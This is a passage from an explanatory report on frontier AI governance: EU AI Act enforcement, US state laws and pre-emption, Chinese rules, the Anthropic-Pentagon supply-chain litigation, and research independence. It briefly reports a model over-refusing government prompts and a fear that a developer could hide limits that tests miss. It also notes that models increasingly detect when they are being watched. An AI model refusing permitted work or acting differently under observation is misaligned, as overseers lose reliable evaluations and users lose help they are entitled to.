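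The process took a little over nine months from the opening meeting to publication on 10 July 2025. The code came out about ten weeks after its legal deadline and only three weeks before the duties began, which left developers with a nearly finished model very little time to adjust.

### Enforcement, and a delay elsewhere

The Commission could not enforce the duties until a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion. The evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

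The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers about safety, security and outside evaluations. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had stayed out of informal talks with the office. If the answers are inadequate, officials can evaluate a model themselves.

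In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among those the Commission had contacted. These requests do not establish that any company broke the law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

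Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision was very cooperative until August. He saw it from the developers' side. Officials can now demand much of the information they used to request. They have not yet shown that 36 people can win a technical dispute with a company over their evaluation of its model.

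Meanwhile, the EU postponed the Act's duties for many "high-risk" AI systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to start. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. It also added bans, for example on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

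The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Legislators chose fixed dates this time, which helps companies plan. But companies that had prepared for the original date gained little from being ready on time, and others may now wait to see whether the new dates are also postponed.

### American states and the fight over pre-emption

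Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so states have written their own. The leading examples are California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill with a similar design. Illinois legislators also took up a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Utah, HB 286 |
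|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the heaviest duties** | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Much the same group | Much the same group |
| **What they publish** | A safety framework, plus a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework | A safety plan and, for large chatbots that minors may use, a child protection plan |
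| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 15 days |
| **Position in December 2026** | In force since January | Takes effect in January 2027 | Died in the state Senate |

California's law also protects whistleblowers, but it mainly requires developers to describe their safety precautions and follow them. It sets no minimum standard of safety and gives the state no power to stop a release. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic would earn in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. Complying therefore costs little, and the law does little to change which companies are ahead. But it lets officials and researchers check a company's conduct against its public promises.

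Technology companies object more to the number of these laws than to any one of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most of the industry wants federal pre-emption, a national rule that overrides state ones.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried other means, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission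 sought comments on a policy statement claiming that federal rules could override conflicting state laws. None of these measures is a statute, and critics say neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law alone.

Political pressure worked better. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican-sponsored bill that a House committee had passed without dissent, and the bill then died. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a lighter law after xAI and the Justice Department sued, before any court had ruled.

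This helps companies that want fewer rules, but fewer rules do not always make policy more predictable. When Washington, by Mallaby's account, reversed itself over Mythos, Anthropic had no rule it could have read beforehand, whereas a developer in California at least knows what it has to publish.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported another attempt in June, a House draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes one of them, Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He would leave fraud and children's safety to the states and let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That division seems sensible for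 frontier AI because one model serves the whole country, so fifty separate safety tests would add little.

The FRONTIER Act, which House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, was narrower. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan, a Democrat, proposed making the federal rules a floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. A floor suits safety advocates, but companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

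### Promises in place of a statute

Trump's 2026 executive order on AI did not fill the gap. In an essay that June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the government to go further than the order and make testing compulsory for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, among others. He wanted officials to be able to block or reverse any release that failed the tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its own dominance. Anthropic could have that motive and also want relief from the pressure to race.

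On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (2026), described its main terms as internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Meta signed the accord but not the European code, which suggests that a promise is much easier to sign when breaking it carries no fine. A company can drop such a promise when competition gets harder, much as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

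At the start of December the United States still had no federal statute on frontier AI, but Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. It would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. A developer planning a model for late 2027 can't know which American rules will apply to it.

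### China regulates the service

Chinese rules regulate services offered to the public more than the models themselves. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The measures don't apply to systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China. Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

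A developer in China therefore knows that it has to deal with officials before it launches a public chatbot. It is less able to predict what they will accept, because the measures also require content to respect broad political values. The state learns a lot about services and their providers. This check could miss an extremely capable model that a company keeps internal, although a one-party state has other ways to find out about it.

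Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared what governments mean by the same words in official texts from 2023 to 2025. They measured which terms tend to appear within 15 words of each other. "Safety" was most closely linked to "health" in EU documents, "robustness" in American ones and "stability" in Chinese ones. They conclude that the three governments use the same words to regulate different things. That may be too strong, because word associations can't show how officials apply a rule, and the American texts include a Biden order that Trump has since revoked. But the finding is a good reason not to assume that governments that all promise "safe AI" agree on what a company must do.

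### The retreat at the summits

In 2023 and 2024 a common approach among governments looked possible. They met at Bletchley Park in Britain and then in Seoul to discuss AI safety, and several set up public institutes to test models. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) shows how quickly this changed. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, and the G7 leaders' statement on AI that year did not contain the word.

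Trump's return explains part of this, but Kraus points out that France had changed its position earlier. In late 2023, about 18 months after proposing to bring general-purpose models into the AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing strict rules for them. In between, the French developer Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that the Act could kill the company. A government has more to lose from strict rules once its country has a frontier developer.

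The summits never produced binding law, so the retreat did less damage than the change of language suggests. Some of their work also survived. At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which California later made compulsory for large developers, and Kraus notes that several of the institutes kept testing models together. The retreat probably did more harm to preparation for a crisis. The London think tank Chatham House doubts that durable international rules will come before one, because neither the US nor China wants to limit its own developers or let outsiders verify what they do. By November 2026, according to Uuk's newsletter, the EU was hoping for a global deal after the American elections.

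### Is broad participation worth the trouble?

The case for inviting everyone to help make the rules is that frontier AI endangers people who will never be a developer's customers, and they have a claim to be heard. Officials also need experts who don't work for the companies. Chatham House notes that Britain's first budget for its institute, £100 million over two years, was less than the largest developers spend in a week. A regulator advised only by those developers may not notice what they leave out.

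The European record gives only modest support to critics who say that broad participation is slow. The code, which had 1,000 participants, was about ten weeks late. The technical standards for high-risk systems, written by a committee that *Regulating AI Agents* describes as drawn largely from industry, were late enough to help delay the duties for those systems by more than a year. Congress has passed no frontier AI law in the 17 months since the Senate's 99 to 1 vote, even though it didn't have to consult a thousand organisations in working groups. The White House Accord was the only one of these efforts that moved quickly, and it has no legal force.

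The complaint that open processes favour well-staffed companies is much better founded. Corporate Europe Observatory found that many campaign groups had one or two people following the entire code. A group gains little from being invited if it can't read a long draft in time or meet the people writing it. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them, although they knew their presence would make the result look more legitimate.

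Officials could fix some of this cheaply by sending every participant the same draft on the same day, publishing the minutes of meetings with developers and paying for a few full-time experts to represent groups that can't afford them. The EU has since taken a small step in this direction. Uuk reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs in November, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views.

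Despite its faults, the code is some evidence against the strong claim that at most two of the three groups can get enough of what they want. The law behind it binds Meta, which did not sign the code, as well as the companies that did. If the AI Office enforces that law evenly, a careful developer should not lose European customers to a careless one. Governments gained the power to find out what companies are doing. The researchers' gains are the most fragile, because the code requires outside evaluation but lets the developer appoint the evaluator.

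## What happens when a government wants a use that a developer forbids?

Governments both regulate and buy frontier AI, and a military customer may want uses that a developer's safety researchers consider too dangerous. In 2026 the American government and Anthropic went to court over this. The dispute began with two prohibitions in Anthropic's usage policy, the terms that restrict how its models may be used.

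### The wish to stay ahead

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the military used AI in that war and said humans made the final decisions.

A fully autonomous weapon would remove that last step. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., describes a system that could pick out a target, decide that it met the conditions for an attack and launch the strike by itself. A state that expects a rival to build such weapons may want to have them first even if it thinks they are dangerous, much as firms race to develop a technology they fear.

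The US government also tries to stay ahead by limiting what China can buy. Very few companies can design or make advanced chips, which makes the chips a chokepoint, a scarce input through which a government can control a technology. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading designer, then made versions that fell just below the limits, and officials tightened the limits in 2023.

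The policy changed direction several times under Trump in 2025. In April his administration stopped Nvidia from freely selling the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. In May it scrapped a Biden plan to limit chip exports to most of the world. By August it had agreed to allow H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.

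Wanting an advantage doesn't commit a government to a single policy. Blocking chip sales slows Chinese developers, while allowing them earns money for American firms and may keep Chinese customers dependent on American chips. But a chipmaker could hardly plan around a rule that changed every few months. Trump also ordered the US armed forces to give up one of the most capable American models less than three months after he offered China better chips.

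### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Until late 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, seems to have been happy with Anthropic. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

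Military users had a version called Claude Gov, with looser terms than the public one. The terms allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two bans and could not see what the department did with the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a contract that allowed Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put a similar term into every contract to buy AI.

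Anthropic refused to let Claude run lethal weapons without a human because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. It also refused the surveillance use because it thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

The first reason is a technical judgement that a developer is well placed to make, and better models or more testing could change it. The second is a judgement about American law, on which Anthropic has no special authority. Congress can rewrite surveillance law if it is out of date, but it has been slow to legislate on AI, and a developer that supplies the tool in the meantime helps bring about the surveillance it objects to.

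Relations got worse after a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January 2026 capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in the operation while talking to a military software vendor. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's competence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that the company did not object to that use.

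On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei replied publicly on the 26th that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

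At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

Hegseth issued formal designations under two laws on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, who had written the four-page memo justifying the designations, emailed Amodei about a possible contract to say, "I think we are very close here."

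### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to file in two courts because one of the laws sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose conduct counts** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
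| **What the law covers** | The military's national security systems | Information technology bought across the federal government |
| **Where Anthropic sued** | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| **Result** | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic was not the kind of adversary that § 3252 describes. Congress passed the law in 2010 out of concern about attacks through foreign technology, and the Pentagon's early instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Lin also found that the law did not let Hegseth ban Anthropic from other agencies or forbid contractors from unrelated dealings with the company.

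The judge, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, also found more broadly that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, in breach of the First Amendment. She relied partly on the fact that the department had long accepted the two bans without calling them a security risk. Michael had also written in his memo that the risk had increased because Anthropic was becoming "increasingly hostile" through the press. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before anyone had completed the formal findings, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic afterwards, despite having portrayed it as a potential saboteur.

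Lin thought Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was inconsistent with calling Anthropic a danger, because using the Act would have meant that the company was essential. But an army can depend on a product and also worry that its maker might withhold it, and both threats would address that worry. Neither is evidence that Hegseth thought Anthropic would sabotage its own software.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, and that Anthropic does so by deliberately training Claude to refuse some tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The judges said they had no reason to doubt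 the company's noble intentions.

This reading could cover many suppliers. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a biological weapon, so on a literal reading each of them manipulates its product too. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade group, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty.

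The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since she had interpreted a narrower law. The difference between the laws explains why the courts disagreed about what a supply chain risk is, but not why they disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Lin held that the refusal alone would not have led to such measures.

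Distinguishing between dropping a supplier and blacklisting it resolves part of the disagreement. The Pentagon was demanding the same term from every AI supplier, so it would probably have stopped buying from Anthropic even if Amodei had never spoken to a journalist. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to stop buying. Without retaliation as a motive, it is much harder to explain why the president banned Claude from housing and health agencies, or why Hegseth tried to stop a defence contractor from using it for unrelated work.

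### Would Claude have performed as needed?

The majority had three reasons to think the Pentagon could not count on Claude. Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into the model. Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked more than once. And the argument over the operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would do what it needed.

The evidence for the second reason is rather weak. The government's lawyers in California repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the majority counted such refusals even though Anthropic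 had later resolved them.

The government also had to abandon its most alarming claim. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic showed that it can't access, alter or switch off a model once the military has installed it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it.

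The department then fell back on a narrower fear, which Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* describes as the possibility that Anthropic would secretly build limits into a future model and the Pentagon's tests would miss them. This is technically plausible, since no set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose model might do. But it is equally plausible for any developer's model, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its rivals'.

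The remaining question was whether the Pentagon could trust the company. A company with strong moral objections to a use has more reason to sabotage it than a company with none. But a company planning secret sabotage would be foolish to announce its objections and offer to help the customer switch to another supplier, as Amodei did. The majority asked whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, a question on which judges usually defer heavily to the military. It did not have to decide whether sabotage was likely.

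Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Anthropic fell outside the law's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department". Her dissent is hard to dismiss as partisan or as hostility to the military, because she was appointed by a Republican, George H. W. Bush, and in April had joined the other two judges in refusing to suspend the designation while the case went on.

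On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's argument that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. Anthropic also objected that Hegseth had acted without first giving it notice and a chance to respond. The majority had treated the procedural failings as harmless because following the procedure would not have changed his decision.

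On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Unless it reverses the ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. The ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the government.

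### Who should decide?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress can pass laws to limit him, but neither can easily control a software company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must remain with accountable officials. It adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger an operation even if the supplier means no harm. The institute, which supports Trump's policies, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington.

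Practical problems strengthen the argument. Suppose an officer wants to search the phone records of 10,000 Americans for contacts of one suspected spy. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is mass surveillance, and the officer may not have time to ask. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to either ban. Anthropic presumably meant to offer flexibility, but a military planner could easily take it as a veto. An army that bought models from five developers might also have to learn five sets of rules.

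Anthropic's best argument is that it was refusing to sell something, not trying to direct the military. The Pentagon could still build autonomous weapons with another company's model or its own. Amodei publicly accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. A supplier also knows things about its product that the customer may not. If an engine maker says its engine will fail above a certain altitude, the air force should want to know, even if the law allows pilots to fly higher.

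Punishment makes such warnings less likely. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers among the people who understand the technology best. Anthropic makes a similar argument about refusals in its petition for a rehearing, saying that the ruling puts American firms at risk of punishment for saying no to the Pentagon (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

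The engine comparison works well for autonomous weapons and badly for surveillance, because Anthropic's objection to surveillance was not mainly that Claude would fail. But even a purely moral refusal does not justify a blacklist if the government can buy from another developer. The government has a stronger claim when it has no alternative, for example if it is at war and one developer has a model that no other can match. By Hegseth's own account this was not such a case, since he told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised these concerns.

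### What rivals did, and what it cost

The Pentagon had a replacement for Anthropic within hours of the break, when OpenAI announced a deal to supply it. Amodei complained in a memo to his staff, which later leaked, that the safeguards OpenAI said it had agreed with the department were "safety theater", though as the head of a rival company he had an obvious interest in thinking so.

The race models would lead one to expect this, and Hegseth's January order increased the pressure. Careful developers often ask for a rule that binds all their competitors. The order did bind them all, but it required them to accept any lawful use.

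Rivals took the contract, but many people in the industry opposed the blacklist. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists briefs for Anthropic from four technology trade groups, former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Even companies willing to accept the Pentagon's terms had reason to fear a government that could blacklist a supplier.

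The $200 million agreement, spread over two years, was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Losing other customers was a larger threat. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the California court that if all the measures stood, it could lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026.

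Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report, says Anthropic still claims to have lost billions in business. No court has set a figure, and Anthropic has a legal interest in a high one. Lin's temporary order in March also stopped the broadest measures after only four weeks. The dispute did not cripple Anthropic, which has grown and listed successfully in November, but a smaller developer with more government customers might not have survived it.

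The government also suffered, because it lost access to a model that Hegseth had credited with "exquisite capabilities". It struggled to maintain the break. By April, according to news reports cited in the California ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's hacking model.

### When a safeguard looks like a fault

Anthropic was a fairly predictable supplier in one sense, because it named two forbidden uses and kept to them. But the Pentagon wanted to know that Claude would carry out any lawful order. When a limit is clear, the customer knows exactly when the product will not help. A safety researcher finds that useful, while a commander may worry that the tool could fail in battle.

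More effective safeguards can make this conflict worse. Researchers have good reason to prefer limits trained into a model, because a contract can't physically prevent a forbidden use. A military customer has reason to fear trained limits more than contract terms, because it can't override them in an emergency. The two bans at the centre of this dispute were only contract terms, but the D.C. Circuit relied heavily on Anthropic's practice of training restrictions into Claude, so the company's wider safety work counted against it.

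Officials can also come to see a narrow limit as a much broader one. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of a news story, quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic forbids using Claude for weapons development and battlefield management. According to RedState, which is unsympathetic to the company, Anthropic had allowed weapons development. The California record shows that only two restrictions remained in dispute by the end of the talks.

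Other developers can avoid Anthropic's position by accepting every lawful use, as the Pentagon asks, or by keeping some limits and saying less about them. Quiet limits would be worse for the military than public ones, because officers might discover them only during an operation.

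## What makes safety research independent, and who can take that away?

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it had many other customers. But a safety researcher who wants to study Anthropic's newest model before release can get access only from Anthropic, and she may find something the company would rather not make public.

A researcher's independence depends on access to the model, on money, and on freedom to publish findings and warn people. Somebody can usually take each of these away, and who can do so depends on where the researcher works.

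| | Access | Money | Publishing and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company staff** | Widest of all, until the employer moves or dismisses them | Salary and shares from the employer | The employer decides, though the law protects some warnings |
| **Outside evaluators** | Whatever the developer agrees to show them | Donors, governments or the developer itself | Their contract with the developer decides |
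| **Universities** | Public products, which a developer can cut off, and open-weight models, which it can't | Government grants, companies and foundations | Free to publish, but a funder may lose interest |
| **Government institutes** | Voluntary agreements that a developer can end | The national budget | Ministers set the remit and can change it |

### Access, and the promise not to sue

Most university researchers use frontier models through the same service that customers buy. The terms of service usually forbid attempts to get around the model's safeguards, but a researcher has to make such attempts to find out whether the model would help someone make a weapon. The developer can close her account for this, and in the United States it might also sue her under laws against hacking or breaking digital locks.

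*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers for a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue over good-faith research, and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to suspend the researcher's account. Both would cover only people who follow disclosure rules, such as telling the developer about a flaw before telling the public. Because a criminal could still pose as a researcher, the paper suggests that developers let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, or at least give suspended researchers a proper appeal.

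Adoption of legal protections for AI safety researchers has been patchy. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption that would have protected them from the law on digital locks. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for finding software flaws, published a standard safe harbour that AI developers can choose to adopt.

The European code of practice goes further. Developers that signed its safety chapter promise some outside evaluators free access to their models, and promise not to sue or suspend those evaluators for good-faith testing or for publishing the results. Developers may delay publication by at most 30 working days, except in unusual cases. But each developer writes its own criteria for choosing these evaluators, so a critic may still not qualify.

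When a finished model's weights are open, researchers can download a copy that nobody can later withdraw. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit, measures what advanced AI systems can do. Of the 22 risk assessments and model evaluations in its *Featured Research*, only three had no company involvement, and all three covered Chinese models that anyone could download. Safety researchers therefore have a professional reason to like open weights, even if they think publishing them is dangerous.

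A researcher can't learn from a downloaded model how its developer trained it, or what the developer is running internally but hasn't released. To find out, she needs the developer to invite her in or hire her.

### Money from companies and governments

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) examined about 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, using funding information from Scopus, a database of academic publications. Industry funded under 2% of the papers in 2015 and more than 11% in 2020. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited each other.

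Companies may simply fund researchers who were already doing well, so these numbers do not show that companies buy influence. The study covers AI research in general, and its data end just as ChatGPT appeared. It probably also undercounts company support, since authors don't always declare free computing or a part-time job. Still, 11% is far too low to amount to a corporate takeover of the field.

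Companies may have more effect on which questions researchers ask. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) compared safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing and training models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear afterwards, such as bias. A company that publishes everything it finds can still leave the public uninformed about whatever it chose not to study.

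Government money has conditions too. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research funding for Harvard after the university rejected its demands, including over hiring and admissions. A federal judge ruled the cuts unlawful that September, but a laboratory can lose a lot of staff during a five-month freeze.

To stay independent, METR relies mainly on donations, has not accepted money from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced around $71 million in new commitments, according to METR's *Updates*. Britain's AI Security Institute is one of its donors, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. With this many funders, METR could probably survive losing any one of them. But AI companies also give it a significant amount of free access to their models, and donors couldn't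 replace that access for models that aren't for sale.

### Warnings from inside

Company staff know the most and have the most to lose by talking. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms at Vox, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from the promise. The company said it had never taken back anyone's shares, but the threat can keep people quiet even if the company never acts on it.

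California's SB 53 now gives some protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The protection against punishment does not cover engineers in other roles, or safety researchers who go straight to a newspaper.

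The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can protect people who go public, but usually only if the authorities ignored an earlier report or the danger is imminent. American senators introduced a national AI whistleblower bill in May 2025, but Congress has not passed it.

These protections may not cover people like Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his stock options vested, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. His posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. SB 53 might not have covered him because he worked on pretraining, the initial stage of training a model. Whistleblower laws are also not designed for warnings like his, which concerned the companies' whole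 direction rather than a broken rule.

Other researchers raised concerns without leaving their companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), wrote publicly in September that AI had a non-zero chance of destroying humanity within a decade. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned that models can increasingly detect when someone is watching them, which makes their behaviour in tests less informative.

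Axios reported on 24 November that researchers and executives at both companies disagreed about how fast to go. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) relays its account, which drew on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with the internal discussions. Some researchers were confident that humans could keep control of much more capable systems. Others wanted to stop training new models for now, and some accused managers of putting the race ahead of safety.

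Twenty interviews can't show how common these views are, and worried people have more reason to call a journalist. But much of the concern was about models the companies had not released. Neither readers nor universities can test those models, so the public has to choose between trusting the executives and trusting the dissenters.

### Government institutes depend on ministers and on developers

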